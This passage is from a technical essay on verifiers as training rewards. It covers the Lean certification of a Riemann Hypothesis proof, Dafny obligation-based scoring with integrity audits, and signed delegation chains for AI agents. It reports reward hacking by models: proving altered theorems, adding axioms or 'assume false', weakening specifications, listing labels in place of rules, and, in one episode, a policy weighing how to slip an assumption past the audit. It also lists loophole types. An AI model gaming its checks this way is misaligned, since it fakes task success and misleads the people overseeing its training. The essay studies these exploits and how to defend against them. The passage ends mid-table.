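On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof with 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers four questions Buzzard had set out the week before in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

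The first question is whether the formal statement is right. It was part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it long before this proof existed. The second question is whether the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did. The third is whether the code proves that statement and not a similar one. The communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

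The last question is whether the proof is valid. Compiling a Lean project can run code that its author wrote, and malicious code could tamper with the result. The communities therefore exported the proof as plain data, which can't run code, and gave it to several checkers. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records how far the checks had progressed by the evening of the release.

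| Check | Result on November 20 |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | No rejections |
| nanoda, on the full export | Accepted |
| con-leche, newest version, on the full export | Accepted |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted, five files only after a higher step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | No verdict |
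| Lean's kernel, on the full export | Still running |

The older versions gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. The five files that lean4lean initially failed to finish contained long computations. Neither result was evidence against the proof, so software that reports only "pass" or "not pass" would have been misleading. By the next day, Lean's official kernel and con-ron had also accepted the export.

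These checks are very unlikely to have accepted a flawed proof, because an error would have had to get past several kernels written by different programmers, two of which have correctness proofs. Nobody had to understand the argument to establish this, and the communities say they look forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas.

### The software around the kernel

In training, the software around the checker, called a harness, extracts the proof from the policy's output, runs Lean and converts the result into a reward. If the harness gives Lean the wrong input or processes the result incorrectly, the policy can be rewarded for a false proof even if Lean's kernel works perfectly.

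In an early example, at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs depended on a bug in Lean, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. In the version of Lean that the model's developers used, one tactic could fail and fill the gap with a placeholder without giving a warning. Niels Voss points out, in a discussion that began with Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, that listing the axioms the proofs relied on would have exposed the problem.

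In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran such an audit on the 7B version of the model. They used PutnamBench, a set of university-level competition problems in Lean, and compared independent attempts at a full proof with a tree search that breaks each problem into smaller goals. The table counts proofs that compiled and contained no visible placeholder but still depended on the placeholder axiom.

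| Attempts per problem | False proofs from independent attempts | False proofs from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

The counts rose with the number of attempts, as expected from selection. Vamshi and Yang do not claim that tree search caused the higher counts in the last column. They did no training in this experiment, so the model had already learned the behavior.

### LongCat-Flash-Prover

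*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) reports a clearer case of reward hacking during training. The 560-billion-parameter model writes Lean proofs with help from Lean's error messages. During reinforcement learning, its pass rate surged near step 80 because it had found ways to satisfy the checks without proving the theorems it was supposed to prove.

The team repaired the checker by adding a legality check, which converts the Lean code into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the code, and requires the theorem in the proof to match the original. The team then ran both the old and repaired checks on 1,024 outputs from the exploiting model, and did the same for a model trained after the repair.

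| Model | Passed the old checks | Passed the repaired checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting model | 97.6% | 27.9% |
| Model trained after the repair | 68.6% | 48.7% |

The exploiting model scored 29 points higher than the other model on the old checks but about 21 points lower on the repaired ones. At least 69.7% of its outputs passed the old checks and failed the repaired ones. The surge in the old pass rate was therefore mostly false acceptances, and a developer who looked only at that rate would have kept the worse model.

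At least 19.9% of the second model's outputs also passed the old checks but failed the repaired ones. Some of these may have failed only because a strict comparison rejected a harmless rewording of the theorem. The repaired pass rate may therefore be lower than the true rate of valid proofs, or higher if some loopholes remained.

LongCat's team and Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe several kinds of loophole:

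- The policy changes the theorem or its conditions and proves the new version.
- It adds an axiom that assumes what it should prove, or leaves a hidden placeholder.
- It uses a shortcut that relies on the result of compiled code, which adds the whole compiler to the trusted base.
- It changes the setting in which Lean compiles the proof, so that the code no longer means what it appears to mean.
- It triggers a bug that makes Lean report success for a proof the kernel hasn't properly checked.

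### What comparator adds

The Lean developers address most of these loopholes with Comparator, the program that matched the statement of Fermat's theorem. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file with the theorem and a placeholder for the proof, and the untrusted author supplies a solution file. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same theorem, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

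With this separation, the policy no longer controls the statement. If it changes the theorem in its own file, the comparison fails. The axiom check catches hidden assumptions and the shortcut through compiled code.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but say it would not address the DeepSeek-Prover bug. Vamshi and Yang's results suggest it would catch at least some of the affected proofs, because the placeholder appeared in those proofs' axiom lists. Comparator can't rule out an undiscovered bug in the kernel, so its online version now also runs nanoda.

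A formal check also can't establish whether the challenge file states the right theorem. Rute argued in December 2025 that the community needed ready-made challenge files for well-known open problems, so that an author couldn't choose a convenient formulation. The Riemann hypothesis had one because Mathlib already contained the statement. For a new lemma in an ordinary paper, someone has to write the statement and someone else has to check it.

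### When the formal statement is not the intended one

Even a short formal statement can misstate the intended theorem. In Xena, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b and c can be any of Lean's natural numbers and n is at least 3. This version is false because it doesn't require a, b and c to be positive. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though no valid proof of it exists.

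If a formal statement leaves out a hypothesis by mistake, it is stronger than intended and may be impossible to prove. If it leaves out part of the conclusion, it is weaker than intended and may be too easy to prove. If its hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so the theorem is vacuously true. A policy gets full reward for proving a vacuous theorem, but no reward when the statement is impossible to prove.

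Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in five widely used Lean benchmarks, including MiniF2F, and in copies that other groups had modified. Their programs searched about 10,000 entries for common hazards. For example, a familiar-looking formula can mean something unexpected because Lean gives every arithmetic operation a value. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 for natural numbers.

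The search produced 4,833 findings. About 400 of them came with mechanical proof of a serious problem, such as a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses or an unsound axiom. Dividing 4,833 by 10,000 would suggest that almost half the entries are wrong, but this would be a mistake for several reasons:

- The five benchmarks contain 6,844 problems, so the 10,000 entries include multiple versions of the same problem.
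- A single problem can produce several findings.
- Many findings are warnings. The program flags a division, for example, if it can't prove that the divisor isn't zero, even if the problem guarantees this in a way the program doesn't recognize.
- The programs can't detect a statement that is well formed but means something else, so they also miss errors.

One of the paper's examples shows why a defect needs careful interpretation. A linear algebra textbook exercise takes a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V to a space W. It asks for a proof that V has a subspace U such that U shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and T maps U onto the range of T. The Lean version in the ProofNet benchmark leaves out "finite-dimensional".

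The theorem doesn't need this hypothesis, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does. Any basis of the null space can be extended to a basis of V. If U is the span of the added vectors, then every vector in V is the sum of a vector in U and one in the null space. T sends the second part to zero, so T has the same range on U as on V. In infinite dimensions, extending the basis requires the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms.

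The formal statement omits the exercise's assumption of finite dimension, so it is more general but still true. Proving it also solves the exercise, but a proof that relies on finite dimension will fail. The missing hypothesis could therefore lower a benchmark score but couldn't inflate it. Other defects do inflate scores, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found effects in both directions when they tested provers on corrected problems.

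### Long definitions and incomplete translations

Some statements are much harder to check than Fermat's. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its final theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

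Buzzard considers a proof the best evidence that the classification theorem is stated correctly. A careless mistake in the definition of one of the groups would probably make the theorem false, and then no proof would pass. This argument works well for random mistakes but less well for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, which training would reward if the policy wrote its own definitions.

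Lean code may also prove less than the accompanying paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, so a reader who sees "checked in Lean" still needs to find out which theorem the code proves.

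Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a valid Lean proof can differ from the written proof it supposedly translates. They give OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow as an example.

Such a mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reward a model for writing it, but it doesn't cast doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do that in general. Their theorem covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often a translation of an ordinary proof goes wrong.

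### A list of answers in place of a rule

Specification gaps also affect simpler programmatic checkers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026) describes models that listed labels instead of finding a rule. In one kind of task, a model reads descriptions of trains, some going east and others west, and must write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "trains with red cars go east."

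A list of the trains' names and directions also passed. The checker tested every link in the condition (each train's direction) but not the joint condition that one general rule should explain all the directions.

To expose the shortcut, Helff and colleagues tested the same output on a second version of the task with the same logical structure. If this version changes only the trains' names, for example, a rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. The method needs no judge to decide whether an answer looks like a real rule.

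Shortcuts appeared in models trained with RLVR, such as GPT-5 and Olmo3, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which were not trained this way. They became more common on harder tasks and when the models used more computation to answer. The two groups of models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that RLVR caused the shortcuts. The controlled training runs are stronger evidence, because training with the original checker produced shortcuts and training with the stricter one eliminated them.

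### Can a policy hack a verifiable reward?

A policy can hack a verifiable reward even though a program decides what is correct. A program supplied the reward for both LongCat-Flash-Prover and the rule-induction models, and in each case the policy learned to collect the reward without doing the task.

A policy has very few ways to earn a false reward if a trusted person writes the statement, the harness allows only permitted axioms, and several up-to-date kernels accept the proof. The remaining risk is mainly an undiscovered bug shared by all the kernels. The kernel bugs of summer 2026 could be reached only through unusual code that sends definitions directly to the kernel, so a policy writing ordinary proofs would be unlikely to trigger a similar bug by accident.

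It's less clear how often models will look for such bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to. But reinforcement learning also reinforces exploits that a policy finds by accident.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". This is a sensible assumption when designing a harness, but it is too strong as a prediction, because Zhang and colleagues' programming model apparently never learned to exploit its incomplete unit tests.

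Programs do have an advantage once someone discovers a loophole, because a programmer can often close it exactly, as Helff and colleagues did. In contrast, new exploits still worked on the judge that Li and colleagues had retrained on known ones. But someone has to notice the loophole first, and a sudden jump in the pass rate helped LongCat's team notice theirs. A policy that slowly learned to exploit a loophole on a few problems would be harder to catch, so it's safer to run the strict checks on every rewarded proof than to wait for a suspicious change in the pass rate.

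The guarantee is weakest when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. LongCat-Flash-Prover learned to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean as well as to write proofs. Lean can confirm that a translated statement is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. The team used a language model to check the meaning, so what Lean's kernel then verified depended on a learned checker.

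## How can a pass-or-fail verifier give a useful training signal?

A strict checker gives few false rewards, but on hard problems it may give almost no rewards, which is known as the sparse-reward problem. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts with identical rewards, so the policy does not learn from problems on which every attempt fails.

If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, a group of G attempts contains both passes and failures with probability

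1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ.

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt passes | Groups with no pass | Groups with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 10% | 43% | 57% |
| 1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.8% |

At a 0.1% success rate, the policy would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the problem is easy to miss because the usual training curves look stable while the updates do little.

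One remedy is to avoid groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, an algorithm that detects these groups and samples again. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept only training problems that their Lean prover solved in one eighth to one half of its attempts. Filtering like this saves computation, but the policy still learns nothing from problems it never solves. To learn from those, it needs a reward that scores better failed attempts above worse ones.

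### Unit tests and program verifiers

Unit tests can give a failing program partial credit, since it may pass seven tests out of ten. But they only sample the possible inputs, so they can miss errors. A program that should return the position of the first x in a list, but returns the position of the last, will pass every test in which x appears at most once.

A program verifier tries to prove that a program is right for every input the specification allows. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, is a common choice. Its specifications consist mainly of preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which the result must satisfy. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the search program three postconditions. The returned position must lie between 0 and the length of the list. If it is less than the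 length, x must be at that position. x must not appear at any earlier position.

The program looks at each position i in turn and stops when it finds x. Dafny can't try every list, so someone has to supply loop invariants, statements that hold each time the loop begins another pass. The main one here is that x does not appear before position i. Dafny then turns the program into proof obligations, including these:

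- The invariant holds at the start, when i is 0 and there are no earlier positions.
- If the invariant holds before a pass and x is not at position i, it also holds for position i + 1.
- When the loop stops, the invariants imply the postconditions.
- The program never reads past the end of the list.
- The loop eventually stops.

An SMT solver, a type of constraint solver, tries to prove each obligation. The first three obligations form a chain, and the same short argument works for lists of any length.

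Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re:Form* that Dafny's verifier is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes fails to confirm a valid program. Unit tests make the opposite mistake, since correct tests can pass a wrong program but never fail a correct one.

Tests are useful alongside a verifier because they can expose a weak specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), test assertions consistently detected postconditions that were too weak, even when Dafny had verified the program against them.

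### Turning failed obligations into a score

When Dafny rejects a program, it lists the obligations it could not prove. Ma and colleagues turn this list into a reward. They train an agent that has up to 20 turns to write a program, run it, read the verifier's errors and submit revisions. It trains on two tasks, annotation repair and code generation. In annotation repair, the agent receives a correct program and must supply the missing invariants and other proof annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and must write both the program and the annotations.

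The reward sorts obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as not reading past the end of a list), loop invariants and termination. Let N be the number of obligations that the task requires in a category, and e the number of failures that the verifier reports there. The share proved is

r = max(0, N − e) / N.

The obligation ratio, Ω, is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that the task uses:

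Ω = Σ(w × r) / Σw.

For code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. For annotation repair, invariants have weight 1, postconditions 0.5 and the rest 0.25.

Ma and colleagues fix each N, the total number of obligations, before the policy starts. Otherwise the policy could raise its score by adding easy obligations. For example, a program with 2 of 4 obligations proved has a ratio of 0.5. If the policy's own annotations counted, it could add 16 invariants that are just "true" and raise the ratio to 18/20, or 0.9.

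The weights also prevent a program from earning too much credit for trivial invariants. When every category had equal weight, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition in a simple case.

For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues add extra obligations called hidden probes, which the policy never sees. They take the annotations from a known proof, insert each one into the submission as an assertion, and test whether the policy's own annotations are strong enough to prove it.

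Inserting the probes as loop invariants would make them too easy to pass, because the verifier may assume a loop's invariants while checking that each iteration preserves them. On submissions with only vacuous annotations, most of the probes passed as invariants, and about a third as many passed as assertions. The team also dropped probes that held without any annotations. This left most DafnyBench repair tasks with no probes, so the probes mainly help on harder tasks.

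### An audit that outranks the verifier

A policy can also pass the verifier by changing the specification or by making Dafny assume what it should prove, so an integrity audit checks every submission for both.

The first part extracts the specification from the submission and compares it with the original, ignoring formatting and the order of clauses. The second part searches for commands such as "assume", which make the verifier accept a claim without proof. This search uses a list of known commands, so it could miss one that isn't on the list.

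A submission's score is Ω, minus 1 if the specification changed, minus 3 if the proof contains a forbidden assumption, and plus 2 if the program verifies and passes the audit. An agent that never submits gets −1.5.

Consider a hypothetical code generation task with four postconditions and two safety obligations. The first submission honestly proves three of the postconditions and one of the safety obligations, so

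Ω = (1 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1/2) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

The second submission deletes the postcondition it can't prove. Dafny reports no failures, so Ω is 1, but the audit subtracts 1 and withholds the bonus. The third submission keeps the specification but adds "assume false", which lets Dafny prove anything. Its Ω is also 1, but the audit subtracts 3.

| Submission | Reward from Dafny's verdict alone | Ma and colleagues' score |
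|---|---|---|
| Honest partial proof | 0 | 0.67 |
| Deleted postcondition | 1 | 0 |
| Forbidden assumption | 1 | −2 |

The verdict alone would rank both invalid submissions above the honest one. A complete, honest proof would score 3.

This scoring also lets GRPO learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose four honest attempts score 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Their advantages are about −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give all four an advantage of 0. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the best failure here is reinforced nearly as strongly as a correct answer might be in another group. If partial credit goes to the wrong kind of failure, training will reinforce that failure just as strongly.

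### Two episodes from training

In one annotation repair task, the program had to decide whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The policy's four submissions scored 0.33, 0.67, 1.00 and 3.00. Under a pass-or-fail reward, three would have counted as failures and one as a success.

The first submission included the false invariant that the count never exceeds one. The second replaced it with a correct invariant, but Dafny still couldn't prove the postcondition because it did not infer that the first i elements are the whole array when i equals the array's length. The third reached a ratio of 1 but did not verify. Its only remaining failure was an assertion the policy had added, which was not among the fixed obligations. The last submission stated the missing fact, and Dafny accepted the program.

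In the second episode, no program could meet the specification. It required a whole number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y exceeds x by more than 2, but no such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The policy identified this problem and wrote "assume false". Dafny accepted the program, but the audit also found a missing part of the specification, so the score was 1 − 1 − 3, or −3. On its next turn, the policy considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

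### How much did the richer reward help?

Ma and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare training methods on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. The table shows the share of held-out tasks that passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised training on reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
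| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Obligation-based reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The model trained with the obligation-based reward solved 28 more of the 124 held-out code generation tasks than the model trained with the pass-or-fail reward, but only two more of the 129 annotation repair tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute the large gap on code generation to groups in which every attempt failed. That is plausible, but the untrained model solved about two thirds of the tasks of each kind, so its average success rate doesn't explain why code generation benefited so much more.

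The comparison also replaced the whole scoring formula, so it doesn't separate the effect of partial credit from the effect of the penalties. The team reported each method's best checkpoint on the held-out tasks, which probably makes all the trained scores somewhat too high.

The policy reached 93.5% with a second model and 88.7% without it. The team trained the second model on annotation repair, froze it, and used it to rewrite the annotations of each submission, keeping whichever version scored higher.

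Most DafnyBench programs are short, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that the benchmark does not fully test proofs that depend on a larger code repository. Ma and colleagues therefore also used SWE-Proof, which pairs real issues in Python projects with small programs that model the required behavior. The Python verifier Nagini checks these programs.

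On SWE-Proof, the code generation score rose from 56.3% to 100%. The paper reports that each evaluation covered all 109 held-out tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 109 gives 56.3%. 18 out of 32 does, and this model's other scores on SWE-Proof's two basic tasks also fit a total of 32. If the 100% comes from 32 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 89%.

With a reward that gives partial credit, annotation repair on SWE-Proof rose from 3.1% to 68.8%. This is good evidence that partial credit can get training started when almost nothing verifies. But models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters never got above 3.4% with the same reward. Partial credit can't help much if the model never gets close enough to finish a proof.

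### From verified models to working patches

A verified model of the required behavior doesn't fix the repository. In a further experiment, the policy also had to submit a patch, and its reward included the results of project tests that the policy could not see. With the frozen helper, the share of held-out issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without the helper, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no statistically clear upward trend.

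This does not show that training on proofs alone improves patches, because training also rewarded patches directly for passing the tests. The two checks also gave different results in the final evaluation with the helper, where 87.2% of the proofs passed but only 72.5% of the patches did. For at least 14.7% of issues, the policy proved its model correct but submitted a patch that failed the tests.

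### Was the audit necessary?

The paper does not compare its results with a run that lacked the audit, and even its pass-or-fail baseline required an honest proof. The available evidence is the share of submissions that failed the audit. At the start of training on DafnyBench, this share was 10–45%, depending on the model. For the largest model, it later fell to near zero.

Some early failures were probably clumsy edits rather than attempts to cheat. In one example, the policy rewrote a loop it should have left alone. Two turns later it submitted an essentially empty program, which Dafny accepted because there was nothing to prove. The audit scored this −0.6, and the policy then submitted a valid proof that scored 3. Since an episode keeps only its best score, a better submission later removes the penalty for an invalid one, and the audit then only ensures that the invalid submission earns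 nothing.

When the specification isn't fixed, a model can pass the verifier more often by weakening the specification. In Re:Form, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for existing programs. When the reward depended only on correct syntax and acceptance by the Dafny verifier, more specifications passed, but their quality kept falling because the policy had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove.

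For example, a program that returns the larger of a and b should guarantee that the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. A specification with only the first condition is true of this program and easy to verify, but a program that always returns a would also satisfy it.

Yan and colleagues fixed this with a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checks two implications:

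reference precondition ⇒ new precondition

reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition).

The first ensures that the new specification covers every input the reference covers, and the second ensures that it guarantees at least as much about the result. With this reward, slightly fewer specifications passed verification, but their quality improved substantially. The method needs a reference specification, which Claude wrote in this case, so an omission in the reference could go unnoticed.

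*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports a similar gap between acceptance and content. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs from one system, but only 1.9% had a proof obligation tied to a function or predicate defined in the specification. The others were not necessarily vacuous, since a meaningful postcondition can be written directly, without such a definition.

### Credit for individual steps in Lean

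Lean also reports where a proof goes wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses this to score each tactic. In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. Later tactics count as failures because they build on a broken step.

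The training method subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's score, applies the result to that tactic's first token, and adds the usual advantage for the whole proof. If one attempt in four succeeds, the tactics in the successful attempt get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. In the failed attempts, tactics before the error get −0.30 and the rest get −0.35. If all the attempts fail, the values are −0.05 and −0.10, so the policy still learns to avoid the broken tactics slightly more than the valid ones.

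Kim and Yun trained two 7B provers this way and tested each on two benchmarks, with 32 and 64 attempts per problem. Adding credit for tactics to a reward for the whole proof improved scores by 0 to 1.4 points. On ProofNet's 186 test problems, a gain of 1.2 points is about two problems. Credit for tactics alone usually did worse than the combination.

The gains are probably small because Lean checks whether a step is valid, but not whether it is useful. A proof can contain ten valid steps that bring it no closer to the goal. Ma and colleagues' obligation ratio avoids part of this problem because it measures how much of the required result the program has established.

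Ji and colleagues tried other finer rewards and got mixed results. Their starting model solved 63.1% of MiniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts each.

| Reward during training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| Plus a term for the number of tactics | 69.2% |
| Plus a bonus for powerful automated tactics | 68.0% |
| Plus a bonus for tactics that reduce the number of open goals | 67.2% |

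The three variants differ from the plain reward by only one to three of the 244 test problems. The extra terms applied only to successful proofs, so they could not help when every attempt failed, and the team had already removed most such problems from the training set. The experiment is therefore evidence against rewarding these features of a finished proof, but it provides little evidence about partial credit for failures.

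The features were also doubtful measures of quality. The last feature gives no credit to a tactic that splits a hard goal into two easier ones, although this is often the right move. The formula for the first, as printed, gives higher scores to longer proofs, although shorter ones are better according to the accompanying text.

Lean's diagnostics did help when Ji and colleagues let the model read the error messages and revise its proof, but still rewarded only success or failure. This method reached the 68.4% in the table, compared with 65.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning without the messages. Much of the gain came from revising during the test, since the trained model's first proofs succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

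### Programs made of several functions

Verifiers such as Dafny handle large programs by checking each method separately. When one method calls another, the verifier uses the called method's specification and ignores its code. This keeps each proof small, but the methods' specifications have to be compatible.

Suppose one method sorts a list and another returns the largest element of a nonempty list. If the first method's specification guarantees only that the result is sorted, both methods verify. But a program that sorts a nonempty list and passes the result to the second method will fail verification, because the first specification doesn't guarantee that the result is nonempty. Each specification is true of its own method, but the missing guarantee violates a joint condition.

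Yan and colleagues built DafnyComp for Re:Form to test whether models can write specifications that fit together. They combined functions from programming exercises into chains, had Claude translate the chains into Dafny, and kept only the programs that verified. They then removed the specifications and gave 300 of the programs to Claude and other models.

| Model | Verified on the first attempt |
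|---|---|
| 14B model after reinforcement learning | 14.0% |
| 14B model after supervised training only | 8.3% |
| Claude | 2.7% |
| Other untrained models | Almost 0% |

Only 7.7% of the best model's specifications were at least as strong as the reference. Models had done much better on single programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model restored the missing annotations in 89% of DafnyBench programs, up from 68% in June 2024. That task is also easier because the specification is provided.

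In these 2025 results, the models had to write everything in one attempt, without seeing Dafny's errors. Claude had needed up to ten rounds of corrections at each stage to build the benchmark, so its 2.7% score does not mean it could rarely solve the tasks with feedback.

*ConVer* (2026) reports more encouraging results for C programs. A language model writes a specification for each function, working down from a property that the whole program must satisfy, and revises the specification when verification fails. Depending on the model, the system verified 82–96% of 45 programs, but only 55–64% of 11 programs with harder loops and recursion. The programs differ from DafnyComp's, so the scores are not directly comparable. Starting from a fixed property has a clear advantage, because the final proof fails if a function's specification guarantees too little.

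### When is a learned score unnecessary?

Some methods, such as HERO, add a learned model's score to a verifier's verdict to tell failures apart. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this is unnecessary for code generation when a trusted specification already exists and the verifier can measure progress toward meeting it. A learned score would bring back errors that a policy could exploit. When they also tried a learned value function, which predicts the reward during training, the training reward rose but fewer held-out programs passed verification.

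A plain pass-or-fail reward may be enough if the policy already solves a fair share of its problems. On DafnyBench annotation repair, the pass-or-fail reward came within two problems of the richer reward, and Ji and colleagues' finer rewards made little difference on problems chosen for moderate difficulty.

Diagnostics are less useful when the policy writes its own specification, because the verifier can only check the program against that specification. Yan and colleagues solved this with a reference specification, and tests can catch some requirements that the policy left out. Without a reference specification or tests, a person or a learned model has to judge whether the policy's specification requires the right behavior.

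## Can credentials and delegated permissions be checked one link at a time?

A program verifier needs a trusted specification, and someone usually has to write a new one for each task. Signed credentials need less of this work because one set of rules determines whether a chain of certificates is valid, whatever names and keys it contains.

### How a program validates a certificate chain

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a name, such as a website's address. A web browser trusts only a small set of keys in advance, called trust anchors. To check a website's certificate, the browser follows a path from a trust anchor to that certificate, usually through intermediate certificates.

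Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, sets out the standard algorithm, which engineers usually call RFC 5280. It starts at the trust anchor and handles one certificate at a time, checking that:

- the signature matches the public key from the previous certificate, or from the trust anchor
- the current date falls within the certificate's validity period
- nobody has revoked (canceled) the certificate
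- the issuer's name is the name in the previous certificate.

Before moving on, the algorithm saves the current certificate's key and name for the next round and tightens the limits on the rest of the chain. If one certificate allows only names under example.com and the next allows only names under foo.example.com, the stored limit becomes their overlap, foo.example.com. The algorithm can also lower the number of further certificates allowed, but never raise it.

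The stored values let the program check joint conditions while it reads one certificate at a time. At the tenth certificate, the stored limit is the overlap of all the earlier limits, so the program doesn't need to reread the earlier certificates.

An issuer can revoke a certificate at any time after signing it without changing the certificate itself, so the program has to consult outside information, such as a published list of revoked certificates. Cooper's procedure assumes that a certificate is good until a list shows otherwise, so it can miss revocations made after the list was published.

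### Permissions that a holder can restrict but not widen

Unlike website certificates, which establish identity, some credentials establish what their holder may do. A holder may want to pass on part of that authority without contacting the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token for this purpose, called a macaroon. Anyone who holds one can add restrictions to it but can't remove existing ones.

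Macaroons use a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code. Suppose a storage service has a secret key K and issues a token with a random identifier. The token's code is

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

Each new restriction uses the previous code as its key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunks 100 to 500 only")

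s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only").

The final holder receives the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The holder needs only s₂ to add a third restriction, but removing "read only" would require s₁, which the holder can't recover. The service has K, so it can recompute the whole sequence and compare the result with the code on the token.

This design needs no test for widening. If a holder adds "chunks 1 to 1,000", the service still enforces the earlier limit of 100 to 500, because it requires every restriction to hold. However, only a service with the secret key can verify the token, which works for a single storage service but is awkward for agents that belong to different companies.

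### A chain from a user to a tool

Several recent proposals for AI agents use public-key signatures instead, so a service can verify a chain without holding any secret. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a draft standard from September, lists eight checks:

1. Every signature is valid, and the first token's signature matches a trusted key.
2. Each later token contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the token before it, so nobody can attach it to a different parent.
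3. The chain is no longer than the first token allows.
4. Each token grants no more than the one before it.
5. No token has expired, and none expires later than its parent.
6. The agent making the request proves that it holds the private key tied to the last token.
7. No token in the chain is on a list of revoked tokens.
8. The request fits within the last token.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a report on customers who pay late. The assistant gives the research to a sub-agent, which uses a reporting tool to read the company's customer database. At 10:05, the tool requests 80 rows from the database and presents four tokens.

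| Signer | Holder | Operations allowed | Rows per request | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company server | User | All | 5,000 | 17:00 |
| User | Assistant | Read and export | 1,000 | 12:00 |
| Assistant | Sub-agent | Read | 500 | 10:30 |
| Sub-agent | Reporting tool | Read | 100 | 10:10 |

This request passes. The program compares only neighboring tokens, but if each token's limit is at most the one before it, the last limit is at most the first, so the tool has no more authority than the user.

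The next table shows what three of the checks would find if the chain had one of three faults.

| Fault | Signatures | Revocation | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent edits its own token to allow 900 rows, then issues the tool's token | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The user revokes the assistant's token at 10:00 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
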